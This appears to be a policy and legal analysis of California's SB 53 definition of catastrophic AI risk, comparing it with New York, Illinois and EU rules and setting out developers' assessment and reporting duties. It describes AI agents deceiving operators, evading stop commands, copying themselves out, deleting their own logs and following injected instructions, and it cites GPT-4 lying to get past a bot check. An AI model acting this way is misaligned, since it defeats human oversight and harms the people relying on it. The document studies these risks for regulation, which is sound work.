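The evading-control clause does not require a crime or a lack of human supervision. Suppose an agent balances the load on a power grid. During a heatwave, the operators order it to restore power to one district. The agent reports that it has, but keeps the power off. The operators can see what is happening, but they need five hours to override the agent, and 70 people die. The agent had permission to run the grid, so this is hardly a cyberattack, and proving the equivalent of murder would be difficult. People were also supervising throughout. But the clause still covers the incident because the agent evaded its user's control.

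"Control" could mean the power to direct and stop a model, or it could mean any rule or safeguard placed on it. Under the broader meaning, an agent that gets around a block on one website has evaded control, even if its user can still switch it off.

The Act's wording supports the narrower meaning. In the definition of "affiliate", control is one company's power over another. Legislators used other words for particular safeguards. The definition of a critical safety incident refers to a model that subverts its developer's "controls or monitoring", and the rules on safety frameworks refer to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The July draft also required certain procedures only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by" the developer, where control seems to mean being able to monitor the model and respond to an incident.

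A model can evade control temporarily. An agent that hides its activity for an hour while it wipes servers has done so, even if its user later shuts it down. A sensible test would be whether the developer or user could have stopped the harmful conduct if the model had not interfered.

"Evading" also suggests that the model does something. Elsewhere the Act uses the broader term "loss of control". If a program freezes, its user has lost control of it, but the program has not obviously evaded anything.

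The committee made a similar distinction in July 2025. It described a boat-racing program that reached its goal in an unexpected way, scoring points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. It then wrote that, "beyond malfunctions", some systems had shown "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". In one test it cited, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision while trying to hire a worker to get past a check that blocks bots. In another test, a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version.

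Some cases would fall between the two groups. An agent might keep working after a stop command because its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks. That is a malfunction in the sense that nobody wanted it. If the agent also took steps to avoid the command, such as moving its work to another machine, it would be natural to say that it evaded control, whatever the cause. This clause does not compare the model's conduct to a human's, so a developer should not need to decide what the model intended.

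### When the developer and the user disagree

A model meets this part of the definition if it evades the control of either its developer or its user. But developers and users often want different things, and a model cannot always obey both. The Act also does not define "user", which could mean a company that builds a product on the model, that company's customer, or both.

A model that openly refuses a user's request for something the developer forbids is not evading the user's control in any ordinary sense. It has disobeyed the user, but the user can still switch it off or use another tool.

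The opposite case is more common in attacks. The hackers in the 2025 campaign got Claude to break Anthropic's rules by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing defences. The Act requires the model to do the evading, and here the hackers did it, though one could argue that the model evaded Anthropic's control by breaking its rules. If tricking a model this way counted as evasion, almost any misuse that broke the developer's rules would count too. The definition would then cover human-directed cyberattacks, and limiting it to unsupervised conduct would have little effect.

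A user might also order an agent to disable the developer's monitoring, or to copy itself somewhere the developer cannot reach. This seems to fit the clause even if the user is watching, because the model evades the developer's control. So a cyberattack that a person directs from start to finish could still involve listed conduct if the agent escaped the developer's control during the attack. Persuading a model to ignore a rule differs only slightly from ordering it to disable the system that enforces the rule, and a court may find the distinction hard to apply.

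Hijacked tools, as in the Binance theft, fall between these cases. If thieves log in and give orders, they have taken control from the company, and the model has not evaded anyone. The case is less clear if an agent follows orders hidden in a document it reads, against its user's instructions. A developer would argue that the person who wrote the orders took control. The Attorney General could answer that the user never gave those orders, and that the agent itself stopped doing what its user wanted.

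### Stolen and openly released models

If a thief copies a model's parameters, the developer loses control of that copy, but the model has not evaded anything. SB 53 covers stolen parameters separately, in its definition of critical safety incidents and in its requirement that large developers describe how they protect unreleased models. A model copying its own parameters to an outside server without permission would be one of the clearest cases of evasion.

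Someone who steals a model is literally its user, so the clause would apply if the model then escaped the thief's control and caused a disaster.

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of its power to monitor or stop the copies that other people run. This leaves little developer control for those copies to evade, but they can still evade their users' control. The developer would therefore need to assess whether an agent running on someone else's computers might resist its user's attempts to stop it.

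An openly released model has one fewer way to meet the definition, but its developer also loses the ability to notice hackers and ban their accounts, as Anthropic did in 2025. An unsupervised cyberattack by an open-weight model would be harder to stop, so the developer should give that risk more weight in its assessment.

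## Harms outside the definition, and how other laws draw the line

A harm that lacks even one element of the definition falls outside it, however large the harm is. If a developer knew that its next model would put ten million people out of work, SB 53 would not require it to assess or disclose those job losses. The Act's ban on misleading statements about risk would not apply either, because it covers only catastrophic risk. An employee who reported the risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

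### Harms that stay out, and what each one lacks

Election interference involves neither the harm nor the conduct that the definition requires. Suppose a political group uses a frontier model to send 20 million voters false messages, each tailored to its reader, and the messages swing the result. Nobody has died or lost property, and persuading people is not listed conduct. If the messages also start a riot that kills 60 people, the harm is large enough, but the conduct still isn't listed. The list does include one form of persuasion, theft by false pretense, which covers an unsupervised agent that lies to people to get their money but not one that lies to get their votes.

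Discrimination usually meets none of the definition's requirements. If a bank's model turns down 300,000 loan applicants because of their race, the applicants lose an opportunity rather than property they owned. Refusing a loan is not a listed act, and each refusal is a separate event. A hospital model that wrongly ranks Black patients as less urgent might cause 70 deaths over a year, but those deaths don't come from a single incident, and the ranking is not a listed act either. State lawmakers have mostly dealt with discrimination in other statutes. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals concentrate on subjects such as bias and discrimination.

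Harm to individual chatbot users does not arise from a single incident, as SB 53's definition requires. If a companion chatbot encourages suicidal people and 80 of them die over two years, there are 80 incidents. SB 53's list of crimes also omits encouraging someone's suicide, although doing so deliberately is a felony under section 401 of California's Penal Code.

Job losses can be enormous in money terms. If companies use a model to replace 40,000 workers who earn $90,000 each, the workers lose:

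40,000 × $90,000 = $3.6 billion a year

Job losses caused by AI would be hard to fit within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Wages that nobody has earned yet are hard to call property, employers' separate decisions to replace workers are hard to treat as a single incident, and doing a person's job is not among the conduct the definition lists.

The failure of a service on which many people depend can come close to meeting the definition. Suppose 400 hospitals order drugs through software built on one model, and a bad update makes the model confuse two drugs, killing 90 patients in a night. The harm is large enough, it comes from one incident, and the developer contributed to it materially. But the model did nothing on the definition's list of conduct. It attacked nobody, an honest mistake is not murder on the better reading of the Act, and a model that malfunctions has not evaded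 anyone's control. The developer might have to report the deaths afterwards, because "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death is a critical safety incident, but it would have had no duty to assess the danger before releasing the update.

Damage that builds up over many small events also lacks a single incident. Suppose programmers at 500 companies use a model that keeps writing the same security flaw into their software. Over two years, different hackers find the flaw and destroy $4 million of data at each company:

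500 × $4 million = $2 billion

The conduct is missing too, because people did the hacking.

SB 53 leaves all other law on these harms in place. It overrides recent local rules only if they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city could still try to regulate how those companies handle election messages. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by contrast, allows only the state to regulate frontier models, whatever the harm.

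### Lawful activity of the federal government

Even a harm that meets every element falls outside the definition if the risk comes from "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this and other exclusions late in the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of the final text.

A military cyber unit might release an AI agent into an enemy's power grid, where the agent, working alone, destroys $1.6 billion of equipment. Without the exclusion, the company that supplied the model would have a catastrophic risk to assess, because the Act lists cyberattacks whether or not they are crimes, nobody supervised this one, and the damaged property can be anywhere. The exclusion takes this risk out of the definition if the operation was lawful.

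The exclusion matters less for killing. If an unsupervised drone running on a frontier model kills 70 enemy soldiers in a lawful strike, its conduct would probably not be on the list even without the exclusion, because a human who did the same would not be guilty of murder.

The definition still covers unlawful federal activity. If a developer could foresee that a federal agency might use its model to wipe an American company's servers without legal authority, it would have to assess that risk like any other. The definition does not exclude the activities of state police or the armed forces of allied countries. It is unclear whether a private contractor that runs an operation for the Pentagon counts as "the federal government".

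The case is harder if the military agent in the power grid ignores an order to stop and spreads to hospitals in a neutral country, where 60 people die. The developer could argue that the risk came from the lawful decision to launch the agent. The Attorney General could answer that the deaths came from the model's evasion, which nobody in the government had authorised. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, because on the developer's reading a model in lawful military use could never pose a catastrophic risk by evading control.

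The Act does not specify who decides whether an activity is lawful or which body of law applies. An operation might comply with a federal statute and still breach the international law of war. In practice the developer decides first, when it chooses which scenarios to assess, and it may know little about a secret operation. If the Attorney General disagreed and sued for penalties, a civil court would have to rule on whether a federal operation was legal. American judges are usually reluctant to second-guess military decisions, and the federal government can often keep secret evidence out of court. The only evidence might be a government lawyer's opinion that the operation was lawful. The word "lawful" will therefore probably change the outcome only when a court or an official inquiry has already found the activity illegal.

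### Conflicting federal contracts

Under another clause, in section 5 of the enacted text on AGORA, the Act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. This clause suspends a duty that the developer would otherwise have, but does not change what counts as a catastrophic risk.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model for the Navy, and its own engineers use the model too. The contract forbids the laboratory to tell anyone outside the federal government about the model's tests, but SB 53 requires it to send Cal OES regular summaries of its assessments of internal use. The laboratory cannot obey both, so it does not have to report those tests, though its duties for its other models remain. If the contract only made compliance slower or more expensive, it would not strictly conflict with SB 53, and the laboratory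 would still have to report.

The clause matters most for these private summaries. Developers may already redact published documents as national security or federal law requires, but the redaction rule does not mention documents that go only to Cal OES.

The contract need not concern defence, and the conflicting term can serve any purpose. An agency buying payroll software could require the developer to share no test results with any state, and that agreement would weaken the Act. The clause applies to the whole Act, including the whistleblower chapter, so a contract could bar staff from reporting a danger to California's Attorney General. The agency would have less reason to stop them from telling a federal authority.

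New York and Illinois copied the exclusion for lawful federal activity but have no clause on federal contracts. In those states, a developer with a secrecy term in its federal contract would have to argue that federal law overrides state law.

### The laws side by side

As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois law does not require developers to have a published framework until 2028.

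The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is a voluntary guide to meeting binding duties in the EU AI Act. The table includes SB 1047 for historical context.

| Law | Size of harm | Kinds of conduct or risk | Causal words | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident | Expert-level weapons help; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | "materially contribute" | Public information; lawful federal activity; harm with other software to which the model did not materially contribute; lost equity value. Duties yield to conflicting federal contracts |
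| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Same | Same | Same | Same, but no contract clause. The law also exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges, and a state research consortium |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Same | Same | Same | Same, but no contract clause |
| EU Code of Practice | No minimum | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks that the developer identifies | Mostly "enabling" | None for public information. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
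| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number; for cyberattacks and crimes, $500 million in damage also qualified | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; a wide range of crimes with limited human oversight; "other grave harms" of comparable severity | "caused or materially enabled" | Public information; harm with other software to which the model did not materially contribute; harm that the developer's work did not cause or materially enable |

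The three state laws share a definition, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But the same words could come to mean different things in each state, because California's courts must construe SB 53 liberally and the other two laws contain no such instruction.

New York's amendments also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A rule could not change the definition, but it might explain what counts as a single incident or as expert-level help. SB 53 gives no California official a comparable power, so the first official interpretation of these terms may come from New York. A California judge would not have to follow it but might find it persuasive.

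In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. The auditor will probably have to interpret the term "catastrophic risk" to check whether a developer has assessed it as the law requires.

New York's definition changed the most. The amended Act drops the threshold of 100 people and the "intervening human actor" clause, both of which were in the New York State Senate's text of the original bill. After a harm occurs, a developer sued by the Attorney General may still argue that another person or factor was responsible, but that argument does not remove the risk from the definition.

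Other lawmakers are copying California. As of June 2026, a pending Massachusetts bill had the threshold of 50 people and covered loss of control, while a Michigan bill had neither, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also largely follows the states' definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passes it and overrides SB 53, the federal definition will probably still exclude most of the same harms.

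### What the EU Code adds

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must assess harmful manipulation, which broadly means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The group's false messages to 20 million voters closely fit that description. A developer whose model could do this on a large scale would have to assess it as a systemic risk in the EU even if nobody died.

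Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's suggested areas include public mental health, discrimination and democratic processes. The Code's weapons category is wider than California's because it covers accidents, such as a virus escaping from a vaccine laboratory, as well as attacks.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk also excludes some harms. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread widely. One bank's biased loan software would not qualify, though the Act has separate rules for credit scoring.

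The EU rules also cover more models. Their strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above California's threshold and around 15 more were between the two.

The American and EU rules differ less on the size of harm than CSIS suggests. CSIS compares the American threshold of more than 50 people with the EU's "serious incident", which can be the death of one person. But the EU term determines what a developer must report after the event, and SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents that cause a single death, such as loss of control of a model.

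### What SB 1047's catch-all would have covered

In the text on AGORA, SB 1047's catch-all covered only harms to "public safety and security". The drug mix-up at 400 hospitals would have had a good chance of qualifying, because 90 deaths in a night is comparable to the mass casualties elsewhere on the list. Election interference would have depended on how broadly a court read "security". Job losses would almost certainly have been excluded.

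Some other parts of the definition were also wider than SB 53's. It covered almost any serious crime that a model committed with limited human oversight, so an AI agent that deliberately burned down an oil refinery would have met the conduct test. It also counted the combined damage from a "series" of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

SB 53's definition will slowly widen as inflation lets smaller real losses meet its fixed $1 billion threshold. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in 2036 will buy what about $744 million buys in 2026. SB 1047's dollar amounts would have risen with inflation every year.

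### The dispute over a narrow definition

Supporters of a narrow definition can argue that it keeps developers focused on the worst dangers. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. If most firms were not testing properly for those risks, a longer list might have led them to test everything less thoroughly. But SB 53 was not yet in force at the time, so the index may show what firms do without a legal duty rather than what they can do with one.

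Harms under a narrow definition are also easier to measure. Researchers can test in trials how much models help with weapons, as Hong and colleagues did, and casualties can be counted against a threshold of more than 50. No similar line separates harmful manipulation from ordinary politics. Critics can answer that "material", "expert-level" and "meaningful" are also inexact, and that researchers can measure persuasion by comparing people's beliefs before and after they talk to a model. But a state that defined harmful persuasion would invite a First Amendment challenge, which better measurement would not solve. This seems the best reason to leave manipulation out of an American statute, though it does not apply to service failures.

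A wider definition would also burden companies, since every added risk means more tests, more staff and more published summaries. CSIS observes that the heaviest state proposals failed while more modest ones became law. However, the main objections to SB 1047 did not concern its catch-all. A wide definition would also burden developers less under SB 53, which does not block releases as SB 1047 would have. Developers that have signed the EU Code already have to assess manipulation.

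Howell, an American Enterprise Institute writer, offers a different defence in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026). She argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that frontier developers cannot and should not be expected to do it alone. This works well for discrimination, because a bank can examine its own loan decisions. The drug mix-up is harder to handle this way, because each hospital can check its own software but may not know that 399 others depend on the same model. The developer is much better placed to know.

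The main argument against the narrow definition is that it covers disasters that may never happen and leaves out harms that are far more likely. California's legislators evidently thought one of those harms, the danger to young chatbot users, was real, since they passed a separate law about it. The best reply is that frequent harms leave evidence, so victims can sue, regulators can investigate and lawmakers can write specific rules. With a single disaster that kills thousands, nobody gets the chance to learn from smaller ones first. That is a good reason to require developers to assess sudden, large harms in advance. But a failure that kills 90 patients in one night is also sudden and large, so the reply does not explain why SB 53 leaves it out.

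Widening the definition might achieve little by itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". If that is right, a longer list of risks would require more disclosure but set no new limits on what developers may release.

Critics can also object that a definition with so many elements gives developers many ways to avoid an assessment. Suppose a company's lawyers think a dangerous scenario has an 80% chance of meeting each of five disputed requirements: a material risk, a material contribution, a single incident, listed conduct and no exclusion. If the five questions are independent, the chance that the scenario meets all of them is:

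0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

No single doubt is large, yet the lawyers could honestly advise that the scenario is probably outside the definition.

Defenders of the definition can reply that large developers must assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and cannot rule out scenarios one at a time. A model that can break into companies under a person's direction can probably do some of it alone, so a developer that tests for hacking ability will also learn about supervised attacks, which the definition leaves out. This reply is sound wherever an excluded harm depends on the same ability as an included one. But tests of hacking or weapons knowledge would not reveal that 400 hospitals rely on one model, or that a chatbot is making suicidal users worse.

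## What a large developer must assess, when, and for whom

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, several of which involve assessment, and to comply with that framework (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). The developer must also summarise its assessments, publicly when it releases a model and privately to Cal OES when it uses models internally. No sentence in the law orders a developer to assess catastrophic risk, so what it must assess depends heavily on what it has written in its framework.

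### The framework

Five of the ten subjects concern assessment. The developer must describe how it approaches:

- setting and applying capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it treats a model as possibly posing a catastrophic risk;
- reducing the risks that it finds in this way;
- reviewing its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally";
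- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The other subjects are industry standards, updates to the framework, security for unreleased models, incident response and internal governance.

Suppose two large developers each train a new model and let their staff use it for two months without testing it. One has promised in its framework to test whether every model can help with weapons before any employee uses it, and to have an outside laboratory repeat the tests. The other has promised to test "where appropriate". The first developer has broken the Act, but the second can argue that it complied, even though it ran the same risk.

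*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three company frameworks that use vague wording about outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". The Attorney General would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

It is less clear whether a developer could decline to assess catastrophic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess these risks, which suggests that a developer could say it doesn't. The statute's text better supports a minimum requirement. It defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no assessment protocol is not a framework.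 This argument doesn't extend to outside testing, because a large developer must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its assessments, and that extent can be zero.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it starts to implement the Act.

A developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. So a company might drop a planned test on 1 June, release the model on 10 June and publish the change on 1 July. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to comply with the framework on its website, which still promised the test when the model was released. That argument seems right, because the Act requires a developer to publish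 the same framework that it follows.

### Which decisions call for a review

The Act does not define "extensively". Ten researchers running tests on a new model probably don't meet that standard, but 3,000 engineers writing code with it every day do. A harder case is a single team that lets the model work unattended on the company's training code for a week, because few people are involved but the model could do a lot of damage. A sensible framework would consider what the model can access as well as how many people use it.

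The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing and storing a model, but the Act names no point during training at which the developer must stop and review its assessments. If a model becomes dangerous halfway through a four-month training run, the company must review it then only if its own framework includes such a check. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation, which concerns the same gap.

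The clause on models that get around oversight also covers only harm above the threshold. If a coding agent learns to delete entries from the log of its own actions, the developer does not have to treat the deletions in themselves as a catastrophic risk. It does have to consider whether an agent that hides its actions could go on to cause that much harm, for instance by copying its parameters to an outside server and then attacking a hospital network from there.

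### What outside evaluators can see

Charnock and colleagues point out that most outside evaluators test a model through an interface before its release. This works reasonably well for finding out whether a model can help with a weapon. But evaluators learn little this way about internal use, where the danger depends on what the company lets its agents do and how closely it watches them.

In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning that outsiders had access similar to an employee's. The evaluators who later investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI had six days on site and could not question the model involved. Since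 then the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators.

SB 53 requires none of this. A developer satisfies the Act if it describes its approach to using third parties, follows that approach and reports how far they took part. Governor Newsom's September order asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and embedded auditors, according to Moses, so the state may later require what companies now offer voluntarily.

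### The two summaries

| | Public summary | Summary to Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives Cal OES in writing |
| Which models | The model that the developer is releasing | All the frontier models that the developer uses internally, released or not |
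| Contents | Assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework | "Any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know; the California Public Records Act does not apply |

The public summary is part of the transparency report. A developer may put it in a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that many companies already publish with a new model. The developer may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

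The committee compared these reports with the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about lung cancer. The comparison helps explain why developers must summarise the results as well as the tests. But the Act does not specify how much detail a summary needs. A company could write that it ran 12 tests and that the model stayed below every threshold, without giving any scores. Each company also decides, in its own framework, how much a model must change before it requires a new report.

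An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public too, but legislators replaced that requirement with the confidential summary. The committee said the state still needed to see these assessments because the most serious risks may appear well before release, and transparency reports cover only released models. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents. The committee lists no similar report on internal-use assessments, so the public may never learn what the summaries contain.

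A developer that omits a required summary, or makes a materially misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or its compliance, can face civil penalties under the Act.

Under the three-month schedule, Cal OES may not learn about a model until after its public announcement. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, found that Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April. A developer that sent its summaries at the end of January and the end of April could use a similar model for those six weeks without telling Cal OES. The first summary to cover it would arrive 23 days after the announcement. The Act also calls for written updates "as appropriate", which could require an earlier notice, but the developer first decides whether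 an update is appropriate.

A schedule other than every three months must be "reasonable". A yearly summary would be hard to defend when a company replaces its best model several times a year. A developer could more easily defend a schedule tied to events, such as sending a summary within ten days of giving staff a new model. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

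### Whether "any assessment" means there must be one

The Act requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. On a plain reading, a developer that made no such assessment during the quarter does not have to send anything. Commentators often describe a stronger duty. Delaney and colleagues, for example, write that companies must report on their internal-use risks every three months.

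But a developer that made no assessment may have broken a different part of the Act. Its framework must cover the assessment of risk from internal use, and it must follow that framework. The outcome depends on the reason for the gap:

- A company promised an assessment every quarter and skipped one. It owes no summary, but it has failed to comply with its framework.
- A company promised an assessment whenever staff start using a more capable model, and no new model arrived that quarter. It has done nothing wrong. A short note to Cal OES explaining the silence would still be wise.
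- A company wrote nothing about internal use in its framework. It broke the Act when it published the document, whatever it did later.

The word "any" also widens the duty. The public summary covers only assessments that the company conducted "pursuant to" its framework. The Cal OES summary has no such limit, so it seems to include assessments that the framework never called for. If a security team studies whether a new agent could copy itself out of the company and concludes that the agent could not, the study is still an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, even though the framework did not require it and it found little risk. The committee's analysis supports this reading, because it describes the summaries as covering assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk. A court would probably agree with a developer, however, that an engineer's two-line message about a worrying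 test result is not an assessment.

The Act also does not specify who must have made the assessment. If an embedded evaluator gives a company a report on the risk from the company's internal agents, the words "any assessment" seem to cover it. Under this reading, the company could not omit an unfavourable outside report from its summary.

### A model in internal use from March and on sale in July

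Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue in 2025, which makes it a large frontier developer throughout 2026. In its framework, it promises to test each model against its thresholds before extensive internal use and before release, and to assess the risk from internal use every quarter. It has kept the default three-month schedule.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
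| 1 January | The Act takes effect while the company is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Have a framework on its website |
| 2 March | Thirty researchers start to test the finished model | Nothing yet, if this use is not extensive |
| 16 March | The company opens the model to 2,500 staff and lets it edit training code unattended | Test the model and review the results and safeguards before deciding |
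| 31 March | The quarter ends | Send Cal OES a summary of the internal-use assessment |
| 18 May | An outside laboratory gets access to test the model | Publish nothing, because access for evaluation is not deployment |
| 30 June | The quarter ends | Send a second summary, covering the new quarter's assessment |
| 14 July | Customers can buy access | Test and review again before deciding, and publish the transparency report by that day |
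| 30 September | Staff still use the model | Send a third summary |

Twenty-nine days after staff begin using the model, Cal OES receives the first summary that covers it. The public gets its first required information after 134 days. If the company had chosen a six-month schedule, Cal OES would have waited 120 days, until two weeks before the release.

If the company never released the model, it would not have to publish a report on it, however many staff used it, but it would still have to send the summaries to Cal OES. If the company had earned $400 million in 2025, it would have to publish only a short report on 14 July. If the model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train, the company would have no duties for it.

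### Who and what is exempt

A smaller frontier developer does not have to write a framework or summarise assessments. Its transparency report must include only the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns danger. Delaney and colleagues describe the framework and internal-use duties as applying to frontier developers in general, but the Act places them only on large ones. A developer's status can change from year to year. For example, one that earns $450 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027.

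A developer does not have to publish the summary when it gives outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it, but it probably does when it makes a limited release to customers. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and had no plans to sell it generally. This looks like deployment, because the partners were using the model to find flaws in their own software rather than evaluating it. Anthropic did publish a system card.

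A developer does not have to summarise its assessments of risks outside the definition, such as tests of how well its model persuades voters. The same is true of a test of whether a model helps a hacker who directs every step, unless the developer also uses the result to judge whether the model could attack a company on its own. The test is then part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer has to include it in its summary.

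### Models below 10^26 operations

The exemption for smaller models has turned out to matter more than outsiders expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). He added that outside estimates had typically been too high.

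*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Because the Act also counts later training, some of these models might still have exceeded its threshold if the figure had covered only the initial run.

Anthropic does not have to publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a model below the threshold, or send Cal OES a summary when its staff use the model. The Act encourages developers to report incidents involving these smaller models but does not require it.

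Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the line, and "most" implies that some of its models are above it. Outsiders have to guess which. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations, and that several versions of its mid-sized Opus model probably used fewer.

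Anthropic assesses models in that range anyway. It published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Nesov places below the threshold, might sabotage the company's work. For its sabotage reports, it has shared internal materials with METR and answered METR's questions. If Nesov is right, SB 53 required none of this for Opus 4.6. Even if the company promised such assessments in its framework, that would probably not make them a legal duty, because the framework the Act requires "applies to" the developer's frontier models, and a smaller model cannot pose a catastrophic risk under the definition. Some of these assessments may still be compulsory in Europe, where the strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations.

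A company that finds ways to train equally capable models with less computation therefore has fewer duties under SB 53. McCandlish acknowledged that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

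Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover a model that took 6 × 10^25, but further gains in efficiency could put later models below the new threshold too. The committee anticipated this in 2025 and wrote that the Department of Technology could use its yearly advice to propose criteria based on what a model can do instead of on computation or revenue.

Anyone checking which models the Act covers must rely largely on the companies, because they usually keep training figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that disclosing Anthropic's figures would have some downside for the company, but that the issue had become too important for it to stay silent.

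### What an internal-use report should contain

SB 53 does not specify what a summary for Cal OES must include, and Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide partly to fill that gap. They consider two ways internal use could go badly wrong: a model misbehaves on its own initiative, or an insider misuses or steals it. For each, they want the company to report evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

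| | A model that misbehaves | An insider who misuses or steals a model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How well it does software and AI research tasks, and whether it can reason covertly | How much more it helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than public models do |
| Motive | How it behaves in "honeypot" tests, which tempt it to break rules, and in real use | Results of security vetting and records of past violations |
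| Opportunity | What systems it can reach, and how well the company monitors it | How many people have each level of access, and what would stop them |

The insider column matters because companies keep versions of their models without the usual safety filters, and an employee using one might get help with weapons that a customer would not. Delaney and colleagues would send the insider evidence only to regulators, because publishing an account of the defences could help someone get around them.

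Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, concentrate on how the company uses its models. They want to know:

- what share of its internal computing goes to running these models;
- how long agents work without a person steering them;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors;
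- which uses the company forbids.

They would have companies update test results at every major internal release or every 90 days, whichever comes first. That would cover a model that a company starts using just after its quarterly summary.

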